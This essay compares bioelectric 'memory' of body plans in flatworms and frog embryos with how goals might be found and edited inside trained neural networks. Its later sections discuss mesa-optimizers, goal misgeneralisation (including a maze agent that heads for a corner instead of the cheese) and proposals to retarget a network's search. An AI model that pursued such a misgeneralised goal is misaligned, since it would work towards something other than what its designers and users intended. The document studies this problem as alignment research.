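Every cell has a small voltage across its outer membrane, called its resting voltage. Pumps in the membrane move ions (charged atoms) in and out of the cell, and some ions leak back through ion channels, which are proteins with a pore. This usually leaves the inside negative. A cell is depolarised if its inside becomes less negative and hyperpolarised if it becomes more negative. A tissue's bioelectric pattern is the distribution of resting voltages across its cells.

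Neighbouring cells also connect directly through channels called gap junctions. Ions pass through these junctions, so well-connected cells drift towards the same voltage, and a border can form where connections are poor. A drug that closes gap junctions can therefore change the pattern without acting on the channels that set each cell's own voltage.

Researchers use fluorescent dyes to see the voltage pattern. The usual one, DiBAC, carries a negative charge, so more of it enters depolarised cells and they glow more brightly. In a normal planarian, the head glows more brightly than the tail. But the animal is opaque, so the dye shows only the outer few layers of cells, to a depth of about 50 micrometres.

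### The worms that seemed to escape

Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues (2009) used octanol, an alcohol, to block the gap junctions in freshly cut pieces of the planarian *Dugesia japonica* (*Long-range Neural and Gap Junction Protein-mediated Cues Control Polarity During Planarian Regeneration*). Pieces grew a head at each end, each with its own brain. The review *Innexins* recounts that the team got the same result by silencing the genes for three innexins, the proteins that form gap junctions in these worms, so some other effect of octanol is unlikely to have been responsible. When the researchers cut the two-headed worms again, without any drug, the worms regrew two heads.

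Octanol did not have this effect on every worm, and researchers had assumed that the others were unaffected. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*. They cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms, put the trunks in octanol within half an hour, and moved them to spring water after three days. Three weeks after the cut, 25% of nearly 600 trunks had two heads, 72% looked normal and about 3% had grown into eyeless, shapeless forms.

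The team then cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the first cut, and 23% of 155 grew two heads. If octanol had not affected these worms, all of them should have regrown one head, as untreated pieces of this size always do. The rest looked normal again, and roughly the same proportion of them grew two heads after later cuts. Durant and colleagues call the normal-looking worms "cryptic". Two-headed worms never reverted on their own, and all 100 that the team recut grew two heads again.

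The treatment thus left normal-looking worms with about a one in four chance of growing two heads each time they were cut. Leaving out the failures, about 75 of 100 treated worms look normal after the first cut, 56 after the second and 42 after the third. After a second dose of octanol, 24.5% of 439 cryptic worms grew two heads, so the odds didn't change. Even neighbouring pieces of one worm could turn out differently.

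Durant and colleagues looked for differences between cryptic and untreated worms. In the cryptic worms, genes typical of head tissue were active only at the front, a tail gene was active at the back, and the stem cells were in their usual places. The groups were small, mostly 5 to 13 worms, and the team acknowledges that an undiscovered gene might differ. The voltage did differ, because the tails of cryptic worms were depolarised, like heads.

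However, the comparison covered only cryptic worms that went on to grow two heads, so it doesn't show whether those that regrew normally also had depolarised tails. If they did, the dye can show that a worm's odds of growing two heads have changed, but not which body it will grow. If only the worms that grew two heads had depolarised tails, researchers could use the dye to predict each worm's next body, which would be a much better measure of its target.

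The team also tried to reverse the change. The dye had suggested hyperpolarising the tissue, which the drug SCH-28080 does by blocking one of the membrane pumps. When two-headed worms were cut and treated with the drug, 34% of 102 regrew a single head and a tail, and stayed that way through at least four more cuts. All 102 untreated controls remained two-headed. Among cryptic worms, the drug reduced the number that grew two heads to 1 of 100, and the others went back to regrowing one head every time.

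### Why Levin calls it a memory

A cryptic worm has one head but may grow two the next time it repairs itself, so whatever guides the repair cannot simply be a copy of its current body. Levin therefore sees the voltage pattern as a stored target, an anatomical setpoint that experimenters can rewrite without changing the genes. This target can differ from the worm's current body, just as a thermostat can be set to 24 °C while the room is still at 22 °C. He compares the worms with deer. Farmers have found that a wound to an antler one year can produce an extra branch at the same place in later years, after the deer has shed the injured antler.

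The two-headed worms look more dramatic than the cryptic ones but are weaker evidence for a memory. *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?* (Fields and Levin, 2020) reports that they have two complete brains joined by unbroken nerve cords, and that the hair-like cilia on the belly point towards the middle from both ends. A trunk cut from such an animal is already symmetrical, so it might grow two heads just because both of its ends are front ends. A worm that SCH-28080 has returned to one head could likewise stay one-headed because it has a tail again. Only the cryptic worms have a present body that clearly differs from the one they can regenerate.

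It is also uncertain whether the depolarised tail is the memory itself or a sign of a memory held elsewhere. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), also from Levin's group, built a computer model of how planarians set their head-to-tail axis, tested its predictions in worms, and found that the nervous system helps direct the pattern. This doesn't contradict Levin, because nerves are electrical too, but a dye that reaches only the surface may not show where the memory is held.

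### A species that undid the change

Octanol had a different effect on another planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*, which has a pointed head with two long flaps. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues treated more than 240 pieces for three days. Most grew one head and one tail, but many of the heads had the wrong shape. Some were round like those of *Schmidtea mediterranea*, some triangular like those of *D. japonica*, and a few had the thick neck and cat-like ears of *Polycelis felina*. Pieces in plain water always grew the normal head, as did pieces in hexanol, a similar alcohol that blocks gap junctions poorly.

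The team measured resemblance by marking matching points on each head and calculating the distance between average shapes, with a smaller distance meaning a closer match. The cat-eared heads were a convincing match, at 0.09 from real *P. felina* and 0.40 from normal *G. dorotocephala*. The other matches were weaker. The triangular heads were as close to normal *G. dorotocephala* heads that had been regrowing for ten days as they were to *D. japonica* (both 0.14). The round heads were closer to *D. japonica* (0.17) than to *S. mediterranea* (0.22), the species they were supposed to resemble. Some of these shapes might therefore be unfinished heads rather than another species' target. Brain shape and stem-cell positions also shifted towards those of the matching species, which counts against this explanation, but the team measured only four to eight treated worms of each kind.

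The changes did not last. Without further injury, the triangular heads became indistinguishable from normal ones by day 30, and the round heads had become triangular. Octanol had also broken the worms' voltage pattern into more separate regions, and the number of regions returned to normal once the heads had. The worms seem to have kept their original target despite the drug and continued correcting towards it. This resembles injecting extra Z1 into the cell with the antithetic controller, where the protein rises for a while and then returns to its old setpoint.

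### Is voltage one link in a chemical chain?

Planarians also have a well-studied chemical system for telling head from tail. Cells release signalling proteins called Wnts, which act through another protein, β-catenin. A wound grows a tail when Wnt signalling is strong and a head when it is weak. If researchers silence the gene *β-catenin-1*, heads appear at any wound, according to *An insight into planarian regeneration*. Fields and Levin themselves list this treatment beside octanol and a depolarising drug as ways to produce the same two-headed worm. Voltage may therefore be only one step in a chain of chemical events, with no more reason to think it stores the target than any other step does.

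One reply from Levin's group concerns timing. Only one gene, *notum*, is known to respond differently at front and back wounds within the first day. It blocks Wnt signalling and becomes active at the front about six hours after a cut. In *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals*, Durant, Bischof and colleagues (2019) used a drug to depolarise cut pieces for only the first three hours. Gene activity had changed by six hours, and the pieces later grew two heads even though the drug had washed out. Voltage can therefore act before the earliest known chemical difference between the two wounds.

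Voltage can also override chemistry that is already under way. Durant and colleagues let ten flatworm pieces regrow in water for two days, by which time a tail gene was active at the back, and then added octanol for three days. The gene's activity disappeared in three pieces and weakened in three more. They also cite earlier work in which the drug SCH-28080 prevented extra heads even after researchers had silenced the β-catenin gene. If voltage worked only by changing β-catenin, the drug should have made no difference.

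That last result may have a more ordinary explanation, though. Tufts Now's *Heads or Tails* (2011) reported that SCH-28080 also stops normal worms from regrowing their heads. The drug might block a late step that every head needs, whatever the chemical signals are, just as a broken heater leaves a room cold at any thermostat setting. This explanation works less well for the two-headed worms that regrew one head and one tail under the same drug, because they could still grow a head at the front wound.

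*Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that ivermectin, a drug that opens chloride channels, also produces two-headed worms when the chloride in the water is at a depolarising level. Octanol, ivermectin and the silencing of innexin genes have little in common except their effect on the electrical network, so side effects are unlikely to explain why all three produce two-headed worms.

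These replies make a good case that voltage helps determine whether a head or a tail grows, but they are weaker evidence that voltage stores the memory. A three-hour signal after a cut could start the process without being what persists for eight weeks in an uninjured worm. Durant and colleagues argue that models based on Wnt cannot explain why the change persists, why the odds are one in four, or why a drug can reset them. That was a fair criticism in 2017, but a gap in the chemical explanation doesn't show that the memory is electrical.

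### A switch with two positions

Octanol closes gap junctions throughout the piece of worm, but it contains no information about heads. The worm's own machinery determines what grows. Adding octanol therefore differs from setting a thermostat to a chosen temperature, because the experimenter chooses only whether to disturb the worm. There are also few kinds of result. Each wound of a *D. japonica* trunk usually grows a head or a tail. Even the four-headed worms that Fields and Levin describe, which Oviedo and colleagues made by nicking the nerve cords, repeat the same front end in more directions.

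A circuit with two stable states could behave like this without storing any picture of the worm. Suppose a wound produces a head signal, h, and a tail signal, w, and each suppresses the other:

dh/dt = 4/(1 + w²) − h

dw/dt = 4/(1 + h²) − w

When both signals stop changing, h(1 + w²) = 4 and w(1 + h²) = 4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (h − w)(1 − hw) = 0, so either the signals are equal or hw = 1. If they are equal, both are about 1.38, but this balance is unstable because any small difference between them grows. If hw = 1, then h + 1/h = 4, so one signal settles at about 3.73 and the other at about 0.27, which commits the wound to forming either a head or a tail.

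The circuit's numbers are invented, but it reproduces two features of the experiments. A brief push can move it from one state to the other, and it stays there after the push ends, even though it contains no plan of the body. If the push only brings the signals close to balance, chance determines which one dominates, so identical worms can turn out differently.

Durant and colleagues are closer to this view than the word "memory" suggests. They call the voltage pattern a bistable switch, and in their model a head pathway and a tail pathway compete at the wound. Normally, a signal travelling from the front of the worm to the back keeps the wrong pathway from winning. Octanol interrupts the signal. The regrown tail is then depolarised, which keeps the signal blocked, so the pathways compete without it again after the next cut. On this account, a cryptic worm has lost a signal that normally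 prevents a two-headed animal, rather than stored the plan of one.

The model still needs work. As they describe it, the contest in a cryptic worm is open at both wounds, which seems to predict some worms with two tails. They report none, so something must still favour a head at the front.

For Levin, the simplicity of the trigger is part of the appeal of bioelectric control, because a simple change can start the building of a whole organ without anyone directing the individual cells. That is reasonable, and thermostats are useful for the same reason. A target also doesn't have to exist as a picture, since the bacterial controller held its setpoint as a ratio of two rates. A two-position switch can still be a goal interface, but it is a narrow one, and octanol switches this one only about a quarter of the time.

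### Double heads that were not passed on

Evidence from another flatworm suggests that having two heads does not always lead to two heads at the next repair, so the two-headed planarians need a special explanation. In *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity*, Tratkiewicz and Gąsiorowski (2025) studied *Stenostomum brevipharyngium*, a microscopic species that reproduces by growing a new head in the middle of its body and then dividing. In one laboratory dish, a few worms began to grow a backward-facing head where the front animal's tail should have been.

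The researchers cut six of these worms into three pieces each. The front piece kept the original head, the middle piece kept the backward-facing head, and the rear piece was the new, normal animal. Three of the middle pieces died. None of the survivors grew a second head, and neither did any of their descendants over dozens of divisions. In another experiment with five middle pieces, three kept the backward-facing head as their new front, permanently reversing the body's direction.

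This is some evidence against a general rule that flatworms inherit a doubled body plan. Fields and Levin had already noted that nobody had shown such inheritance over several generations in *Hydra*, a small freshwater polyp, or in acoels, another group of worms. The lasting change in *D. japonica* may be specific to that species or to the treatment.

But this result doesn't directly test Levin's claim. Tratkiewicz and Gąsiorowski used no drug and measured no voltages, and they suspect either mutant stem cells or a random disturbance of the chemical signals. Their front and middle pieces also each kept a head and had only one end to rebuild, whereas the planarian experiments removed both heads. If anything, the result slightly supports Levin's claim, because it shows that a flatworm with two heads doesn't automatically pass them on, so something must cause them to persist in *D. japonica*.

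### Restoring a blurred pattern in frog embryos

Repairing an existing pattern is easier than writing a new one, and the best example comes from frogs. In *HCN2 Rescues brain defects by enforcing endogenous voltage pre-patterns* (2018), Pai, Pietak and colleagues exposed *Xenopus* frog embryos to nicotine while their brains were forming. About 60% developed major brain defects, such as a missing forebrain, compared with 7% of untreated embryos.

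In a healthy embryo, the strip of cells that will become the brain is at about −50 millivolts and the tissue around it is at about −5. Nicotine depolarised the strip by about 15 millivolts, which reduced this difference. Hyperpolarising the whole embryo would not help, because hyperpolarising the surrounding tissue also causes defects. So the team used a computer simulation of the embryo's ion flows to look for a channel that would act only where it was needed.

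The simulation suggested using HCN2, a channel that opens in cells that are already strongly negative. In the dilute water where frog embryos live, opening it makes those cells even more negative. The experimenters could therefore add HCN2 everywhere, and the embryo's own voltage pattern would determine where it opened. They injected RNA encoding HCN2 into both cells of two-cell embryos. The rate of major defects fell to about 6%, but stayed at about 70% with a disabled version of the channel.

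The repaired brains also worked better. The team shocked tadpoles whenever they swam into red light, then tested whether they avoided it. All 25 untreated tadpoles learned to avoid the light, as did 85% of the 20 that had received both nicotine and HCN2. Only about 12% of the 26 given nicotine alone learned, even though the researchers had picked healthy-looking ones to test.

Nicotine partly blocks HCN channels, so HCN2 might have repaired some of the damage by making up for the blocked channels. That is probably not the whole explanation, because HCN2 also reduced minor brain defects from about 9% to 1.5% in embryos never exposed to nicotine. HCN2 can also act at a distance. In *HCN2 Channel-Induced Rescue of Brain Teratogenesis via Local and Long-Range Bioelectric Repair*, HCN2 in tissue outside the nervous system restored the voltage pattern where the brain would form.

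The frog experiment is better evidence than the octanol experiments that the details of a voltage pattern matter, because the researchers predicted what would restore the pattern and then checked both the voltages and the brains. But HCN2 can only strengthen existing voltage differences. An experimenter can use it without knowing how to build a brain, but can't use it to specify a different brain.

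### How the voltage patterns score

The three cases do differently on the five tests for a goal interface.

| Test | Two heads in *D. japonica* | Head shapes in *G. dorotocephala* | HCN2 in frog embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Partly. Depolarised tails marked cryptic worms that later grew two heads, but the others have no reported reading. | No. The number of voltage regions does not identify the head shape. | Partly. The pattern shows where the brain should form and whether nicotine has blurred it. |
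| Writable | Partly. Octanol works about one time in four. SCH-28080 resets a third of two-headed worms and nearly all cryptic ones. | Doubtful. Octanol alters the first head to grow, but the worm corrects it. | No. The channel restores the original goal. |
| Separable | Mostly. The extra heads are complete and cryptic worms look normal, but about 3% of pieces fail. | Partly. The overall body plan survives, but the brain and stem cells change along with the head. | Good so far. Embryos without nicotine had fewer minor brain defects than usual. |
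| Lasting | Yes. The change persists through repeated cuts. | No. Heads return towards normal within weeks. | Untested. The brain stays repaired, but the embryo does not have to build it again. |
| Open | No. Each wound has roughly two options. | No. The team saw four head shapes. | No. The channel sharpens whatever pattern is there. |

Steering by rewriting the goal partly works in *D. japonica*. The change lasts far longer than the cold state that followed Q neuron activation in mice, and the worm builds the extra head without further help. But the experimenter can't choose which worms will grow one, and can tell only roughly what a worm will do next.

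Testing whether the voltage pattern specifies anatomy in any detail would require depolarising a chosen patch of an intact worm and seeing whether a head grew there after a later cut. In 2017, Durant and colleagues had no way to add ion channels to planarian cells, so they bathed the whole animal in drugs.

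## Where is the goal in a trained neural network?

The planarian researchers could see voltages only near the worm's surface, and could change them only by soaking the whole animal in a drug. Someone studying a trained neural network can read and change every weight and activation. But these numbers aren't labeled, and there may be no group of them that sets the network's goal the way a thermostat's dial sets the target temperature.

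### Training leaves the objective behind

A trained network runs without its training objective, as a very small agent shows. The agent has one weight, w, and steps either left or right. It steps right with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The designer gives a reward of 1 for each step to the right, so the average reward is q. Each round of training moves w in the direction that raises this average:

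new w = w + 4 × q(1 − q)

Here q(1 − q) is the slope of the average reward, and 4 is a step size. If w starts at 0, the chance of stepping right goes from 0.50 to 0.73 to 0.86 in two rounds. The reward is part of the rule that changes w, and the agent contains only w. If the designer later decides to reward steps to the left but does no more training, the agent keeps stepping right.

In a large network too, the objective affects the weights only through the scores it gives during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Suppose one designer rewards the agent for reaching a door, and another rewards an identical agent for reaching something red. If the doors are the only red things in training and both runs use the same random numbers,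 the two agents get the same rewards and updates. They end up with identical weights, so examining the networks can't reveal which goal each designer had in mind.

In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might go to either. Going to the red objects would be goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

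Adding blue doors to the training mazes would separate those two goals, but informative training data do not always determine which goal an agent learns. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the designer rewards the light. The reward arrives ten seconds after the press, so one can tell from the data that it is for the light. But an agent that seeks button presses and an agent that seeks light will both press the button as often as they can. Training scores only their behaviour, so it does not favour either agent.

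Training may even favour the wrong goal because pursuing it takes less computation. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but left them caring about food, company and pain. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. As they acknowledge, this is only an analogy, but it shows that a selection process can produce capable agents whose goals differ from what it selected for.

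### Search or a collection of habits

A network could also do well in training without representing any goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues therefore reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained network that does this a "mesa-optimizer" and its objective the "mesa-objective".

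An agent starts at 0 on a line of 21 squares, numbered from −10 to +10, and its training rewards it for reaching +10. One possible agent stores the number 10 and works out a route to that square. Another stores a rule for each of the other twenty squares, and every rule is to step right. Both agents reach +10 from anywhere on the line, and both go back there if someone moves them.

The first agent will go to −10 if an experimenter changes one number. The second has no such number, and changing one of its rules doesn't give it a new destination. If the rule for square 3 becomes "step left", the agent steps back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever. An observer could fairly describe this agent's goal as +10, but only as a summary of its twenty rules.

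Hubinger and colleagues expect the task to influence which kind of agent training produces. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses. Chess and Go have far too many positions for that, and the best programs of the time used a search procedure that programmers had written by hand. To explain the difference, the paper measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs its own behaviour. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search process that supplies x bits in any situation the agent meets, and divide the rest among ready-made habits. Each situation then gets:

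(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and a search process that supplies 10 bits uses up 500 of that. With 10 situations, habits alone provide 100 bits for each, while the mixture of search and habits provides only 60. With 1,000 situations, habits alone provide 1 bit for each and the mixture provides 10.5. The model therefore favours search when a system faces many different situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs completely different behaviour. Real habits often carry over, as "step right" does from one square to the next, so habits are probably more useful to a network than the formula suggests.

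Other features of training can favour either search or habits. A method for solving any maze can be shorter to write down than the list of turns through one long maze, so training that favours compact networks may lead to search. Training that penalises slow networks may lead to habits, because searching takes time whenever the agent acts. Training also improves a network in small steps, which may make search hard to reach, since half a search process may be useless. A reader's comment under *The Plan* (2025), a yearly research update by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, roughly estimates how much this matters. If a solution has 1,000 parts and does nothing until all of them are in place, the training time is exponential in 1,000. If the parts become useful in groups of at most 50, it is exponential in 50. The commenter hadn't worked through the mathematics, but it is plausible that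 training can find a complicated search process if its pieces are useful along the way.

The two agents on the line are extremes, and a real network could lie between them, for instance by producing ten plans from habit and then comparing them. *Searching for Search* (2022) warns that researchers have very little idea which algorithms networks learn and lack a good general account of what "search" is. This makes it hard to say whether a given network has a goal that someone could edit.

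### Wentworth's proposal

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* (2022), Wentworth explains what to do if a network does contain a search process. He assumes that the AI has an internal concept of something its designers would be happy for it to pursue, such as what the user intends. He also assumes that training has given it a general-purpose search process, meaning one that can take in many goals and return a plan for each.

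Under the proposal, researchers would first find the internal concept they want the AI to pursue, and then find the search process. They would connect the two, by rewiring the network or by setting the search's input, so that the search looks for plans that achieve the chosen concept. The researchers would be steering by the goal alone, without needing to know how the AI will reach it.

The method appeals to Wentworth because it would close the whole gap between the objective designers train on and the goal a network learns, which AI researchers call solving inner alignment. Designers would still have to choose the right goal, a problem called outer alignment. He admits that his post skips over some difficulties. Researchers would probably have to compose their target from several of the AI's own concepts, because no single one would fit. They might also have to repeat the edit throughout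 training to keep a half-formed search process from making the AI dangerous. And he wouldn't want to rely on the method for a superintelligent AI, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

The first assumption depends on what Wentworth calls natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds will learn many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. In his example of a box of gas, collisions between molecules magnify any error in an observer's measurements, so that soon only a few quantities, such as the total energy and the number of molecules, help predict what the gas will do. This is as true for an alien as for a person. One reply to *The Plan* objects that concepts such as love and humour may instead depend on the kind of mind that has them. That seems right to me as far as it goes, so "what the user intends" looks like a safer target than "human values".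 Wentworth made a similar guess in 2022. At the end of 2025 he still had the same plan, but described how networks represent such concepts as a wide-open question.

The method also needs tools that can find the concept and the search process. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a statement by researchers who build such tools, reports that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. This is a serious practical problem for retargeting, which does not benefit from a partial reading of a model. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, pointed out in the comments under Wentworth's post that some other safety methods can use weaker tools. In a debate between two AIs, for example, it could help just to know that one of them is thinking about pathogens.

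### What happens when only the goal moves

Shah's further objection applies even if the tools are perfect. An efficient search needs shortcuts as well as a goal, and the shortcuts may suit only the old goal. His example was A*, a standard method for finding routes. For each square it could examine next, A* adds the number of steps it takes to get there to an estimate of the steps still to go, then examines the square with the lowest total first. The estimate is called a heuristic, and a good one keeps the search from wasting time in the wrong direction.

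Suppose A* starts at 0 on the line of squares, with its goal at +10. For each square n, the search uses the actual number of steps remaining, 10 − n, as its estimate and adds the steps already taken. Every square from 0 to +10 has a total of 10; square 3, for instance, has 3 + 7. Squares to the left of 0 have higher totals, such as 1 + 11 = 12 for square −1. The search therefore goes straight to the right and finds the goal at the eleventh square it examines.

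If an experimenter moves the goal to −10 but leaves the estimate unchanged, the totals stay the same, so the search again begins with the 11 squares from 0 to +10. It then tries −1 and continues left until it reaches −10, the last of the 21 squares. With the right estimate for the new goal, 10 + n, it would have examined 11 squares.

An agent with time to examine only 11 squares would not find the new goal. If it is designed to head for the most promising square it has seen, it will walk to +10, where the old estimate is zero. The experimenter might then conclude that the edit had failed, even though the goal had changed. An outdated estimate can also be worse than none. If the new goal is at −1, next to the start, the search examines 12 squares with the old estimate and at most 3 with no estimate.

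Wentworth replied that a search process can work out its own heuristics. One general method, called relaxation, is to ignore some of the constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze makes it possible to estimate the distance between any two points as a straight line. On the line of squares, the agent would calculate the distance from n to whatever number is in its goal, instead of using a built-in 10 − n as the earlier agent did. Changing the goal would then change the estimate too, so one edit would be enough. Wentworth expects most heuristics to depend much more on the environment, such as the layout of a maze, than on the goal.

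Another commenter gave a good counterexample, the chess engine Stockfish. Its search could in principle be used for other goals, but much of its speed comes from judging whether a move is likely to win the game, which is the kind of shortcut that training for one goal rewards. If someone wanted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, those judgments would be useless, and its stored table of endgame solutions would probably need to be recomputed.

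### How general would the search be?

The disagreement then turned to what kind of agent training would produce. Shah pictured an agent that is one large A* search. Such an agent only ever has one goal, so nothing would stop training from filling it with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth pictured an agent that repeatedly calls the same search routine on smaller problems, as someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle first looks for a route to San Francisco. The routine would stay general because it has to accept a new goal at every call. Researchers would change only the goal of the outermost call, and the routine would set the smaller goals as before.

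Shah had started from the limits of computation. A model that can do 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so the process that generates those plans must already have ruled out nearly all the others. If all ten come from habits formed for the old goal, a new goal only changes which of the ten the agent picks. He conceded that this argument doesn't clearly apply to an agent that keeps calling its search on smaller problems, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting such an agent would fail. He still expected real systems to rely mostly on knowledge specific to their training, with search in a minor role.

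Both sides used people as a test case. Wentworth described a man whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He argued that someone who can take on such varied tasks must have a search process that accepts new goals. He thought researchers with full access to a brain could fix that process on a single target, though the result would be quite unlike a normal person. Shah expected this edit to fail. Wentworth's example is good evidence that people can adopt new goals, but weaker evidence that the edit would work, because people gave the man his tasks by asking him and didn't have to find where his brain represented them.

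One commenter defended retargeting by arguing that the most worrying AIs will be those that generalise well, and so will have fairly general heuristics. The commenter who had brought up Stockfish replied that people are general too, yet are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go. An edited AI might therefore pursue its new goal less well than unedited rivals pursue theirs. The first commenter accepted this but thought that inefficient pursuit could still be good enough, especially if researchers could edit all the relevant AIs. By this point they were arguing about how much less effective an edited AI would be. An AI with a new goal and old heuristics would resemble the mice with active Q neurons, which had a lower temperature setpoint but defended it weakly. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task and the competition, so it can't be settled by arguing about architecture.

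### A search that programmers build

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied that retargeting doesn't require training to produce a search process by luck, because programmers could build one. In the designs he has in mind, a learned world model predicts what will happen, and a separate value function scores how good each thing in the world model is. Researchers could look for a concept in the world model and manually set its value to high, low or neutral.

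This makes the editing much easier, because the researchers know which component holds the values, but part of the heuristic problem remains. A value function normally estimates how well things will go from the current state, so it plays the same role for such an agent as 10 − n did for A*. Setting one concept's value by hand changes the estimate for that concept but not the values the agent has already learned for related things.

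Byrnes himself listed several open problems. Researchers would have to decide which concepts to value and by how much. Concepts can stop fitting when the AI learns something new or considers a plan that would take the world far from anything it has encountered. A young AI may not yet have the concepts its designers want it to pursue, so they would have to keep it safely contained until it does. An AI's own intentions may be especially hard to find. Researchers can locate its concept of a dog by showing it dogs and seeing which activations change, but they can't show it a picture of its own intention. According to a summary of his updated series, *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, he now gives more arguments against relying on interpretability alone, partly because such an AI would be huge and keep learning.

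### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The goal is hard to find inside the network, and the agent's behaviour alone isn't enough to identify it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about people, but the argument applies to any agent that may be less than perfectly rational.

They split an agent into a reward R, which gives a score to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill and all its biases. If π is the behaviour, then p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R. For every planner there is an inverted planner, −p, which treats each reward as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Give the inverted planner the opposite reward and the two minus signs cancel:

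−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose an agent on the line of squares always goes to +10. It may be competent and want to reach +10, or it may want to reach −10 and always pick the worst available route. More observation can't distinguish the two, because both agents would act the same way. The proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation, gives little reason to reject the inverted one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and the inverted explanation adds only two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the original. In one, the planner ignores the reward and just produces π. In another, the reward is 1 for doing whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues noticed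 that the same method gives a bottle cap the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of someone's wants and biases would be more complicated than these absurd ones. They support this by pointing to how detailed human biases are and how long people have failed to find a simple theory of them. The result about inverted planners doesn't depend on this conjecture.

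People can judge what others want, and they largely agree with each other. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they can do so only because they share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. In the devaluation test, for example, when a rat stops pressing a lever for pellets that have made it ill, psychologists assume that rats want to avoid illness. A rat that wanted to be ill but was very bad at getting what it wanted would also stop pressing. The psychologists' assumption is reasonable for rats. For a trained network, it would be reasonable to assume that training has produced some competence at earning reward, but that doesn't show whether the network is looking for doors or for red things, or whether it represents a goal at all.

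### What access to the inside adds

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show how inner access could help. Alice has a full house and must call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will.

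Alice's behaviour fits both stories, but each story implies a different algorithm. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%; in the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read the algorithm could tell which story is true, provided that the variable called "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning. The variables in a neural network have no names, so researchers have to establish what each one stands for.

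Changing a variable can supply some of the missing information. Suppose three agents all go to +10, and an experimenter has found the place in each where a reward would be. The experimenter writes in a reward for one end of the line and nothing for the other, then sees where each agent goes:

| Agent | Reward only at −10 | Reward only at +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Competent planner | Goes to −10 | Goes to +10 |
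| Inverted planner | Goes to +10 | Goes to −10 |
| Planner that ignores reward | Goes to +10 | Goes to +10 |

Together, the two edits distinguish agents that observation alone could not tell apart. They also remove most of the worry about inverted planners, at least for steering. One network might store a score and act to raise it, while another stores a penalty and acts to lower it. An experimenter who doesn't know which kind a network is can make a change and see which way its behavior shifts.

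The hard part is finding where in the network to make the edit. If an edit has no effect, the agent may have only habits and no stored goal, the experimenter may have changed the wrong numbers, or an old heuristic may be misdirecting the search. Even a successful edit can be ambiguous, because a variable that stands for "door" and one that stands for "red thing" will have the same effect as long as all the doors are red. The experimenter therefore has to test the edited agent in conditions absent from its training, such as a maze with blue doors.

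## Has anyone changed the goal inside a small trained agent?

Researchers have redirected small trained agents by editing their activations or weights, but only towards some destinations, and most of the edits probably didn't change the agent's goal. The best evidence comes from three games. One agent looks for cheese in a maze, another gathers resources and fights monsters in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and several others push boxes onto targets. The networks have about five million weights or fewer, which makes them easy to search, but they may be too simple to contain a goal that anyone could change.

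### A maze agent that learned two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the maze to Evan Hubinger's 2019 idea that an agent might learn to seek a place instead of the reward if the reward is in the same part of every training maze. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later built mazes like this, with cheese as the reward, and trained 15 networks on them.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of those networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It has 3.5 million weights and takes a small colour image of the maze as input. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese lay somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. This behaviour is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent navigated competently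 in both cases.

The team collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at a point they call the decision square. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of these mazes. A simple statistical model was right in 82.4%. It used three distances: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between the same two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner.

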